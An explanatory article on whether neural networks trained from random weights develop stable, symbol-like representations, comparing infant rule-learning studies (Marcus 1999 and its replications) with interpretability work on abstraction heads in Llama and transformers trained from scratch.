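# Can gradient descent from random weights produce stable, symbol-like representations? Trained networks compared with innate knowledge in infants

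## The question and the terms it needs

Nativism and empiricism are rival accounts of where the structure of a mind comes from. Nativists hold that much of it is innate, meaning not learned from experience, while empiricists hold that nearly all of it is learned. For most of its history the dispute concerned people and other animals; *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) is one recent attempt to apply it to machines. Artificial neural networks are an unusual test case because their builders know exactly what a network contained before it learned anything, which was usually random numbers.

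Unlike a network with random weights, a newborn's brain has already developed for months under genetic control. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, cite imaging studies that found adult-like connections in the infant brain and an adult-like layout of responses to faces and scenes in the visual cortex of four-month-olds. Yet infants and trained networks both come to treat the world as a collection of objects, kinds and rules, judging by their behaviour. It is unclear whether their internal representations are also similar. Repeated small corrections to random weights might produce representations as orderly as those that psychologists attribute to babies, or they might produce disordered ones that still give the right answers.

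### A network and one step of its learning

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on some function of the total. The units are usually arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), hidden layers transform it, and an output layer produces a response. The pattern of activity in a hidden layer may be a representation, which here means an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour.

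Random initialisation sets a network's starting weights by chance, and the seed is the number that determines which random weights are drawn. Gradient descent then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) defines backpropagation, the standard training method, as gradient descent applied to a network with hidden layers.

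The smallest network has one input, one output and one weight w, and its output is the input multiplied by w. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and w starts at a random value of 0.5. The output is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w slightly will lower the error. Gradient descent moves w in the direction opposite to the slope, by the size of the slope multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Further steps bring w towards 1.5, where the error is zero. Starting from 2.5 would lead to the same value.

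Adding a second weight in series, so that the output is a × b × 2, makes the final weights depend on the starting point. Any pair whose product is 1.5 gives the right answer. From a = 1 and b = 0.1, gradient descent with small steps settles near a = 1.44 and b = 1.04. Swapping the two starting values swaps the final values. The pair a = 15 and b = 0.1 would fit equally well, but neither start leads there. Real networks have millions of weights or more, and so have far more freedom of this kind.

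### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Hardly anyone defends a completely blank slate. Alan Turing came close in 1950, when he compared a young child's mind to a new notebook, with nearly all its pages empty and hardly any built-in machinery. Lake and colleagues connect this comparison to the empiricism of later network research. But even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner assumed that babies suckle and babble without being taught, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012).

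In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue that the real disagreement between empiricists and nativists is about what they call the acquisition base, the unlearned psychological structures on which all later learning rests. Empiricists think this base contains little beyond sensory and motor representations and general-purpose learning mechanisms. Nativists think it also contains abstract representations and mechanisms dedicated to one domain, such as the early systems for objects, agents and number that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge.

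Several arguments favour the richer innate base. Learning takes time and can be dangerous, so natural selection ought to favour inborn knowledge of whatever has stayed constant and matters for survival. Some abilities also appear so early that experience could hardly have supplied them, which is known as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Cain, in the encyclopedia's current *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, presents these arguments and the problems with the extreme version of the view, in which the mind consists of many inborn special-purpose modules. People live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic by using local knowledge that could not have been built into a module, and human childhood is far longer than that of other apes, which makes most sense if children have a great deal to learn. Empiricists add that a theory with one source of knowledge is simpler than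 a theory with two. Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that the achievements of deep learning vindicate a moderate empiricism, which has more resources than the version its critics usually have in mind.

Trained networks bear most directly on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, whose premise is that a general-purpose learner could not extract certain knowledge from the experience available to infants. A network that learns a piece of this knowledge from comparable experience refutes the premise for that piece, but does not show that infants learn it the same way. A network's failure does not prove that the knowledge is innate, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

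The age at which a trait appears is limited evidence of whether it is innate. On some accounts, including one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, a trait absent at birth can still be innate, as long as its later development does not consist in attunement to the learner's surroundings. Conversely, a trait present at birth may reflect experience. Newborns prefer speech to other sounds, but Zaadnoordijk and colleagues note that hearing in the womb may have shaped this preference.

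### Three ways to be innate

The developmental scientist Jeffrey Elman and five co-authors thought that the word "innate" was used for several different claims, and in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) they distinguished these by what biology constrains. It might constrain representations, by fixing the detailed pattern of connections that constitutes a piece of knowledge. It might constrain architecture, meaning the types of unit, the layout within a region, and the pathways between regions. Or it might constrain only the timing of developmental events. In *Origins of language*, Elman (1999) identified a counterpart in a network for each kind of constraint.

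| What is innate | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | particular synapses and microcircuits | weights that someone sets by hand before learning |
| Architecture | neuron types, firing thresholds, cortical layers, pathways between regions | activation function, learning algorithm, learning rate, number and type of layers |
| Timing | waves of synaptic growth and pruning, the order in which the senses develop | presenting data in stages, learning rates that change during training |

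The 1996 book accepts innate architecture and timing but rejects innate representation, at least for higher-level knowledge in the cortex. Elman's evidence comes largely from surgery on young animals. When experimenters transplanted fetal cortex from one area to another, or rerouted visual signals to auditory cortex, the tissue took on properties suited to its new input. He also contrasts people with the nematode *C. elegans*, whose 959 body cells connect in virtually the same pattern in all genetically identical worms, while even identical human twins differ in their neuronal connections. He cites an estimate that the adult body contains about 5 × 10²⁸ bits of information, compared with roughly 10⁹ in the genome.

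The transplant experiments are strong evidence that a patch of cortex does not arrive with its final wiring. The arithmetic is weaker evidence. The larger figure covers the type, position and connections of every cell in the body, so the same reasoning would imply that the genome cannot specify a liver. The arithmetic rules out a cell-by-cell list but not compact rules of growth. The argument also depends on the book's definition of knowledge as a specific pattern of synaptic connections. The book grants that architecture and timing might strongly favour the emergence of particular knowledge. A nativist who describes representations more abstractly, without tying each to a set of synapses, could accept all the experiments and still call the same outcome innate.

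Either way, the classification is useful for networks. Random initialisation removes innate representation but leaves architecture and timing unchanged. According to the book, all such models have some prior constraints.

### What a random start leaves in place

An inductive bias, or prior, is anything other than the training data that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Two guesses that fit the data are "3,4 -> 5", from a learner who thinks of the number line, and "3,4 -> 3", from one who prefers strings whose characters match the example.

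Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured a network's bias before any training. Their network received seven yes-or-no inputs, which makes 128 possible cases, and answered yes or no to each. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to answer all 128 cases, each a different function. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which function each set produced. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability P(f) of a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) measures the length of a compressed description of its answers and a and b are constants.

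They then trained networks until they answered 64 of the cases correctly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit any such training set perfectly, so a learner that chose among them without bias did no better than chance on the test cases. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution (a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1) weakened the preference for simplicity and made predictions on simple targets clearly worse. For very complex targets, both networks did poorly. So even the width of the random draw builds in an assumption about the world, which helps only where the world is simple. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise uses untrained networks to separate the architecture's bias from that of training, and reports that ordinary multilayer networks have strong biases even though they can represent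 any function.

The optimiser, the rule for turning slopes into weight changes, adds its own bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in succession, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, which is gradient descent on random samples of the data, with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also takes account of how changing one weight affects the slope for another. From identical starting weights, Shampoo produced a hidden representation that occupied fewer dimensions than the other two did. They describe these trials as closer to thought experiments than to a systematic study, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) also reports a difference in bias between optimisers: SGD tends to learn the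 parts of a problem one at a time, a simplicity bias that the newer optimiser Muon lacks.

This is compatible with the findings of Mingard and colleagues, who hold that SGD arrives at functions with roughly the probabilities that random sampling would predict. A prior over functions can explain why networks generalise at all, but the optimiser still affects how a network implements a function internally, which is what matters for a question about representations.

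The loss, the formula that scores errors, also affects which solution training reaches. When one straight boundary can separate two classes without error, many others can too. Gradient descent on losses of an exponential type approaches the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews this result and several similar ones. The choice of data is not strictly an inductive bias, but people make that choice too, and the data can contain a lot of structure. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems. A rule-like representation inside such a model could therefore come from the data rather than the architecture or the optimiser.

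### Four tests for a representation

A representation is *sensible* if its parts match the regularities of its domain. A network that predicts whether a stack of blocks will fall has a sensible code if some part of its activity tracks how far the top block overhangs, and a less sensible one if it relies on cues about colour and camera angle that happen to predict the answer. Researchers usually look for such matches by trying to read the relevant quantity from the network's activity. This method can overstate how sensible a code is, because a quantity can be readable from a hidden layer even if the network doesn't use it.

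*Symbol-like* is a stronger requirement. In "dogs chase cats", the subject is a role and "dogs" is its filler. A symbol-like code for the role stays the same whatever fills it and can combine with other codes by rule, so a system that can represent "dogs chase cats" can also represent "cats chase dogs". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the networks of their day lacked this property, and Gary Marcus later made a related argument about variables in infants' rule learning. Griffiths and colleagues argue that current networks, held to the same behavioural standards as people, combine known parts in new ways to a comparable extent, so the evidence must now come from the networks' internal workings. Internal representations can be only partly symbol-like. For example, one well-studied language-model circuit identifies who receives the drink in a sentence about John and Mary, but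 small changes in syntax break it.

Testing whether the system *uses* a representation requires a causal intervention, which means changing the internal state and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. In language models, researchers have extracted a pattern of activity from a few examples of words paired with their opposites and inserted it into an unrelated context, where the model then also produced opposites. Researchers can rarely do this with infants, and Griffiths and colleagues call such interventions impractical in humans. Developmental psychologists instead infer what infants expect from how long they look at expected and unexpected events. In controlled rearing, an experimenter controls and knows everything a young animal has seen, but must still infer its internal state. A claim that infants represent objects therefore lacks a kind of support that a claim about a network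 can have, however good the behavioural evidence is.

A representation is *stable* if it survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed. Mingard and colleagues trained a thousand networks on the same target from different random starts, and the networks converged on many different functions that all fitted the training cases perfectly. Agreement between seeds also needs a careful definition, because swapping the values of a and b in the two-weight network above does not change what it computes. Another test is to change the finished weights slightly, which should make a well-organised code degrade gently or vary in some interpretable way. Further training is often the harshest test. When Pascanu and colleagues taught a network the digits two at a time, accuracy on the earlier pairs fell with every optimiser they tried, though far more sharply with Adam, a close relative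 of AdamW, than with Shampoo.

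## Infants who learn a syllable pattern in two minutes

A symbol-like code still works when something entirely new fills a role. The best-known search for such a code in infants is *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*. Marcus (1999) and three co-authors played infants two minutes of artificial speech made of nonsense syllables, then tested whether they recognised its pattern in new syllables. The infants apparently did, unlike the neural networks the researchers tried. This became a textbook result, but two large attempts to replicate it have since found no effect.

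### Three experiments

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in a booth with a yellow light in front and a red light on each side. A speech synthesiser produced three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard only ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first and last syllables match, and others heard only ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". Each group heard 16 different sentences three times.

Twelve test trials followed, using four sentences made from new syllables: "wo fe wo", "de ko de", "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko". In each trial, one of the side lights flashed. When the infant turned towards it, a speaker behind the light repeated one sentence until either the infant had looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Time spent looking at the light was the measure of listening. Parents and observers wore headphones playing music so they could not hear the sentences and influence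 the result. An infant who had learned nothing about the pattern should have listened equally long to both kinds of sentence.

| Experiment | Patterns | Listening time, familiar pattern | Listening time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, new syllable set | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
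| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second and third experiments were controls. In the first experiment, some ABA sentences went from a voiced consonant (one that uses the vocal cords, like "g") to an unvoiced one (like "t") and back to a voiced one. The ABA test sentences had the same sequence, so an infant could have succeeded by remembering it. The second experiment removed this clue by using only voiced consonants in the familiarisation syllables, as in "le di le", and mixing voiced and unvoiced ones in the test syllables, as in "ba po ba". Infants in the first experiment might also have noticed only whether a sentence contained an immediate repetition, which ABB does and ABA does not. The third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain one.

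### From new syllables to variables

Marcus and his co-authors argued by elimination. Infants could not have told the test sentences apart by transitional probability, the chance that one particular syllable follows another. In the ABA sentences of the first experiment, "ga" was followed equally often by "ti", "na", "gi" and "la", so each of these transitions had a probability of 1/4. But the infants had never heard "wo" or "fe" during familiarisation, so every transition in both "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" had a probability of zero. Memory for whole sentences would not have helped either, because both test sentences were new. The second experiment rules out memory for sequences of consonant features, and the third rules out counting repetitions. The researchers concluded that infants represent relations between placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third", where any item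 can fill a placeholder. These placeholders are variables, as in algebra, and a rule that relates them is symbol-like in the sense used here.

The conclusion holds only if every alternative explanation has been ruled out, and the three experiments leave one open. An infant who listened only to the last two syllables could tell ABB from both ABA and AAB, because those syllables match only in ABB. The researchers acknowledged this for the third experiment. They replied that infants who listened so selectively could not have succeeded in an earlier study by Jenny Saffran and colleagues, in which eight-month-olds learned transitional probabilities from continuous speech. They also argued that noticing a repetition of new syllables already requires an algebraic rule, since the listener must store the first syllable and compare the second with it. Much of the later dispute is about whether such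 a comparison counts as algebra.

### Why the networks failed

Marcus and his co-authors simulated the task with a simple recurrent network, a design Elman had introduced in 1990. The network receives one word at a time and learns to predict the next. With each word it also receives a copy of its own hidden layer from the previous step, which gives it some memory of earlier words. In these simulations, it could not distinguish consistent test sentences from inconsistent ones.

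The arithmetic of gradient descent explains the failure. Suppose that each syllable has its own input unit, whose activity x is 1 when that syllable occurs and 0 otherwise. A weight w from this unit to a hidden unit changes at each step by

Δw = −η × δ × x,

where η is the learning rate and δ is the slope of the error with respect to the hidden unit's total input. If "wo" never occurs in training, its x is always 0, so Δw is always 0 and the weights leading from "wo" keep their random starting values. The output side has a related problem. The right answer for the "wo" output unit is "off" at every step, so training teaches it to stay off whatever the context. After "wo fe", the trained network has no reason to expect "wo" rather than "fe".

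Marcus made this into a general argument, set out at length in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that standard networks generalise well within their training space, meaning the combinations of input features covered in training, but cannot extend a relation to a feature whose values never varied. In his best-known illustration, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. People who see these examples copy 1111 correctly, but the network answers 1110. Its last output unit has learned only to produce 0, and training on more even numbers would not change that.

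How much a network can generalise therefore depends on how its designer encodes the input. If units stand for phonetic features instead of whole syllables, a new syllable made of familiar features falls inside the training space. Such a network could pass the first experiment by learning the voiced–unvoiced–voiced sequence, but Marcus and his co-authors argued that it would fail the second and third. A network can generalise further if a single unit encodes syllables as numbers on a continuous scale. The one-weight network described earlier, trained to copy 0.2 and 0.4, would learn w = 1 and then correctly copy 0.7 without having seen it. In 1999 Michiro Negishi showed that a simple recurrent network could distinguish the infants' patterns when it received syllables in a continuous code. Marcus replied that a unit that can take any value and treats all values alike already works as a variable.

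Both were right about their own point. Gradient descent from random weights found the copying rule in one code and missed it in the other, so the code supplied an inductive bias. This also limits the claim Marcus and his co-authors made in 1999, that the fault lay in the popular architectures and not in neural networks as such. They pointed to a less common design, by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, that has an explicit mechanism for variables.

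### Networks that had heard speech before

Other critics objected to comparing infants with the simulated networks, because a seven-month-old has heard speech since birth, whereas the networks had been trained only on the familiarisation sentences. Mark Seidenberg and Elman (1999) first trained a simple recurrent network on a large set of syllables to indicate whether each one matched the one before. After further training on the experiment's sentences, the network responded differently to the two patterns in syllables that those sentences had not included.

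Marcus objected that the training signal contained the rule. The network learned from a "same" or "different" label after every syllable, so something outside it had to compare the syllables, and nobody gives infants such labels. This is a good objection to using the simulation to explain where the comparison comes from. But the simulation still shows that ordinary weights can encode whether syllables are the same, and that brief further training can then teach the network a pattern based on that judgement.

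Morten Christiansen and two colleagues avoided labeling which syllables matched. In *A connectionist single-mechanism account of rule-like behavior in infancy* (2000), they used a network already trained to find word boundaries in speech addressed to children. They exposed it to the infants' sentences and reported that it reproduced the infants' preference. But the network represented speech by phonetic features, so it relied on overlap between old and new syllables. If the training-space argument is right, the network should do worse as that overlap shrinks, while a listener with true variables should not.

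Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes (1999) instead used a network that kept the core weights it had learned from the first vocabulary and learned only how to translate a new vocabulary into its existing internal code. Marcus and his co-authors had already rejected an earlier version because it needed examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary, which the infants never received. However, the infants heard each test sentence several times in a row, and a network that adjusted its translation during a trial could have settled faster on a sentence that fitted the old pattern. But the test presented both patterns equally often, so if the adjustments carried over from trial to trial, the network would also adapt to the wrong pattern. This account therefore requires the network to learn quickly within a trial and retain little of that learning afterwards.

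### Repetition without algebra

A simpler explanation needs neither general variables nor prior training on speech. In *Perceptual and memory constraints on language acquisition*, Ansgar Endress, Marina Nespor and Jacques Mehler (2009) proposed that people have one basic mechanism that is sensitive to identical items and another that uses the edges of a sequence as anchor points. Together these would detect "a repetition at the end", which is enough to explain the results of all three 1999 experiments. A listener with only these mechanisms would still respond the same way whichever syllable repeated, but could not represent an arbitrary relation between arbitrary positions, which a system of variables should be able to do.

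If this account is correct, infants should find some patterns much easier than others. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, tested this and other ideas by pooling 63 experiments from 20 reports, with 1,318 infants. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the scores. Infants learned ABB better than AAB, by 0.28, which fits a mechanism that favours the end of a sequence. ABA was not reliably harder than the patterns with an immediate repetition. This may not count against the account, because infants familiarised with ABA often face ABB in the test and could pass by noticing that a repetition had appeared.

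Whether infants learn a pattern also depends on the kind of sound. Marcus and two co-authors (2007) found that infants learned the patterns from syllables but not from tones, instrument timbres or animal sounds. Neither algebraic rules nor repetition detection easily explains this, because a rule over variables should apply to any item and a general repetition detector should detect a repeated tone. However, infants who had first heard the rule in speech could extend it to the other sounds, so what they learned was not tied to speech. Rabagliati and colleagues found that whether a stimulus was meaningful to infants, as speech and pictures of dogs are, explained the differences between experiments better than whether it was speech. Attention may therefore limit what infants show in these tests as much as the form of their representations does.

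### Attempts to repeat the result

The 2019 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. The original three experiments had effects of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19. Rabagliati and colleagues also examined the 36 statistically significant results. If these were all due to chance, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect produces more of them near 0. The p-values clustered near 0, so the researchers concluded that publication bias alone could not explain the effect. This test can show that some of the published effects are real, but it cannot supply the results of failed studies that nobody published, and 17 of the 20 reports were journal articles.

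The psychologist LouAnn Gerken reported one failure in a 2006 footnote. Her pilot work with seven-month-olds, using AAB and ABB, had not reproduced the original result, though her main experiments with nine-month-olds succeeded. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) describe this history in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* and report the closest replication so far. Using the original syllable recordings and the procedure of the second 1999 experiment, they tested 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants listened for 6.52 seconds to sentences with the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds to the others, a difference of 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds in the original.

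In their statistical analysis, the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which counts as moderate evidence for no effect. One laboratory did not randomise the order of its test trials, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the English-sounding syllables may have been too unfamiliar for Dutch infants to learn the pattern from two minutes of listening.

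The third project of ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment, revisited the 1999 study on a larger scale to deal with such differences. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 September, reports the results. The journal accepted the plan before seeing any results, which removed the incentive to report only a success. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months on ABA and ABB patterns, and the main analysis included 650 of them. The laboratories used new syllables chosen to suit infants from many language backgrounds.

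Visser and colleagues found strong evidence that the infants' looking times did not depend on whether a sentence fitted the pattern. Age, exposure to more than one language, and experimental method made no difference. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning when analysed separately. A preprint, *Brief Report*, found no evidence of learning in 86 of the same infants, either at the first test or six months later, when they were 11 to 18 months old.

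Infants could have learned the pattern even if their average looking times show no preference, because some infants prefer what is new and others what is familiar, and the two preferences can cancel out. Gerken's nine-month-olds listened longer to the familiar pattern. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, stress that a long look can mean surprise, interest or confusion, and describe further work in the project that measures brain responses and pupil size. But large studies with these methods can detect a real preference. The consortium's first project confirmed across dozens of laboratories that infants prefer the exaggerated speech adults use with babies. Mixed preferences also fit poorly with the original data, in which 46 of 48 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

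The 1999 effect, at its original size, is therefore not a reliable finding about seven-month-olds. The meta-analysis suggests that infants may learn such patterns under narrower conditions, but they don't clearly succeed at the task, so it no longer sets a standard for networks. This doesn't undermine Marcus's argument about training space, which rests on how the networks learn and on what older people can do. An adult who reads three ABA sentences can complete a fourth in unknown syllables, and a network that can't do this lacks an ability that people have, whatever age they acquire it. Researchers have tested whether newer networks can do it by training them on the same patterns.

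### Newborns and the question of innateness

Even a perfect replication would not have settled whether the ability is innate. The infants learn the particular rule during the test, so only the capacity to represent such rules could be innate. But the infants are already seven months old, and the 1999 data are consistent with both an inborn capacity and one that developed through months of listening. The paper claims only that infants have the capacity.

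Newborns have had much less time to learn. Judit Gervain and colleagues tested them in *The neonate brain detects speech structure* (2008) with near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the cortex. The babies heard ABB sequences such as "mu ba ba" mixed with ABC sequences without repetition, such as "mu ba ge". The ABB sequences produced a larger response in temporal and left frontal areas, and this response grew over the session. When the researchers replaced the ABB sequences with ABA sequences, they found no difference between the responses to ABA and ABC.

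*Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain* (Bouchon, Nazzi and Gervain, 2015) describes the 2008 result as abstract rule learning at birth. The sequences were highly variable, so memory for particular syllables cannot explain it. But a brain that registers immediate repetition would respond in the same way without representing any relation between variables. The newborns' failure to distinguish ABA from random sequences fits this simpler reading, because recognizing ABA requires a listener to remember one syllable while hearing another. *Brain responses to repetition-based rule-learning do not exhibit sex differences*, a later analysis of infant imaging data, includes ABA among the patterns that newborns distinguish from random sequences, but the 2008 experiment does not support that claim.

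Nerve cells could detect an immediate repetition without a general-purpose store for variables. Brain responses usually weaken when a stimulus repeats, so repeating any syllable produces a different response from playing a new one. The weakened response serves as the memory of the first syllable. This cannot fully explain the results in newborns, whose response to repetition was stronger. But the mechanism shows that a system can detect sameness in new items because of how its cells work, with no rule stored in its connections. In Elman's classification, that would be innate architecture rather than innate representation.

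An inborn sensitivity to repetition would therefore not settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists. Empiricists accept some general-purpose learning mechanisms, and one that compares each sound with the next could be among them. Evidence that newborns relate arbitrary positions in a sequence, or that the mechanism serves language alone, would support nativism more strongly. Even the newborn result may partly reflect what the infants heard in the womb.

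## Networks trained from random weights on the same pattern

The simple recurrent networks of 1999 could not extend the ABA and ABB patterns to new syllables. Current language models do so easily, and researchers can examine their internal states to find out how. Researchers can also train a new network from random weights on these patterns alone to learn what a symbol-like code needs to form.

### Three kinds of attention head in Llama

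In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and the first two items of a third example. The items were random tokens, the chunks of text a language model treats as units. Llama supplied the right final token 95% of the time.

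Llama is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its input, and every layer adds something to each vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. From the vector at position i, a head computes a query qᵢ, and from each position j that it can draw on, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Its output at position i is a weighted average of the values:

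oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and d is the length of a key. The position whose key best matches the query contributes most.

The prompt "le di di, wo fe fe, ko ga" follows the pattern ABB, so it should continue with "ga". According to Yang and colleagues, *symbol abstraction heads* in the early layers compare the tokens within each example. The query from the second "di" matches the key of the first, so the head fetches the value stored there. That value mainly encodes the item's position in the example and contains little information about the syllable, so the output is much the same for "di" and "fe". In effect, the head replaces the syllable with the variable B. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt collect the variables from the ends of the earlier examples and predict another B. *Retrieval heads* in later layers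 then find the item that fills B in the unfinished example and return "ga".

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these variables with activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt, saving its activity at some internal point, and inserting that activity at the same point while the model processes another prompt. The ABB prompt above could receive activity from the ABA prompt "di le di, fe wo fe, ga ko". The complete examples in both prompts end in "di" and "fe", and the right answer to both is "ga". Moving a head's output at "di" and "fe" from the ABA prompt to the ABB prompt would therefore change nothing if that output carried only the identity of the syllables. If it carries the variable, the model should treat "ko ga" as the start of an ABA pattern and answer "ko".

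The researchers measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens:

s = [L′(ko) − L′(ga)] − [L(ko) − L(ga)],

where L is a logit in the ordinary run and L′ is the same logit in the patched run. If patching changed the gap between "ko" and "ga" from −6 to −1, s would be 5. The answer would still be "ga", but the patch would have moved the model most of the way towards "ko".

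Finding the retrieval heads required a different donor prompt, "le di di, wo fe fe, ga ko", which follows the same rule but swaps the last two syllables. The model should predict B in both prompts, so only a head that carries the actual token should change the answer.

A fairly small share of Llama's 5,120 heads had significant effects, and these heads appeared in the expected order from early to late layers. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost every head was gone. The patching scores in the paper's first version came from just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, but the removal tests used a separate set of prompts.

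The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about which tokens were in the prompt. Yet a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the representation stays the same whichever tokens are used. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover token information might explain why a model's reasoning depends partly on content, as people's does.

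Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model they tested. The older GPT-2 models did badly at the task and had no robust abstraction heads. The same three stages also appeared when the models solved analogies between letter strings or between words, though some of the heads were different. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and found that they already work while a model is still inaccurate. Patching activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. Poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the mechanism.

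These experiments do not explain where the mechanism came from. Llama learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it structured by rules. Yang and colleagues also mention two possible built-in advantages of the transformer design, which compares tokens directly and keeps the keys used to find an item separate from the value that the head retrieves.

### Learning the pattern from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) removed the influence of ordinary text by training a transformer from random weights on the patterns alone. The transformer had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt contained one example and the first two items of another, such as "le di di ko ga", and the network had to predict the sixth token. They drew the four different tokens at random for every prompt, so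 no token indicated the rule.

The network learned the task and formed three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. The GPT-2 architecture can therefore form such heads, although the pretrained GPT-2 models lacked them. Li and Webb did not find the induction and retrieval heads that Llama uses to apply a rule. Instead, their network stored the two candidate answers in separate parts of the vector at the final position, then rotated these parts depending on the rule, which put the right token where the output layer could read it.

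Decoders trained on one rule and tested on the other confirmed this. In layers 0 to 4, a decoder trained to identify the first candidate's role transferred perfectly to the other rule. From layer 7 onwards, it instead tracked which candidate was the right answer. Llama and the small network thus infer the rule in the same way but apply it differently.

To measure how far a network relied on an abstract code, Li and Webb swapped one role for another inside it. They averaged the vector at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to obtain e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens to obtain e_B. When the network processed a new ABA prompt, they changed its vector z at the third token in every layer ℓ:

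z(ℓ) ← z(ℓ) − e_A(ℓ) + e_B(ℓ).

For an ABB prompt they did the reverse. Given the ABA prompt "le di le ko ga", the network should normally answer "ko", but after the swap it should answer "ga" if it uses the code. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the altered network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

A high flip rate is good evidence of a code that works for many tokens, because the same change, computed from other prompts, controls the answer. But with only two rules, the role of the third token always varies with the rule of the whole example, so the swap could be changing a simple switch between ABA and ABB rather than a variable that the network could use in other patterns. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network might still represent the rule abstractly at a different position, or in a form that adding an average vector does not change.

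### Varied data

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
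| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for the number of prompts is the least informative, because networks trained on few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. They had no general method that the swap could have revealed.

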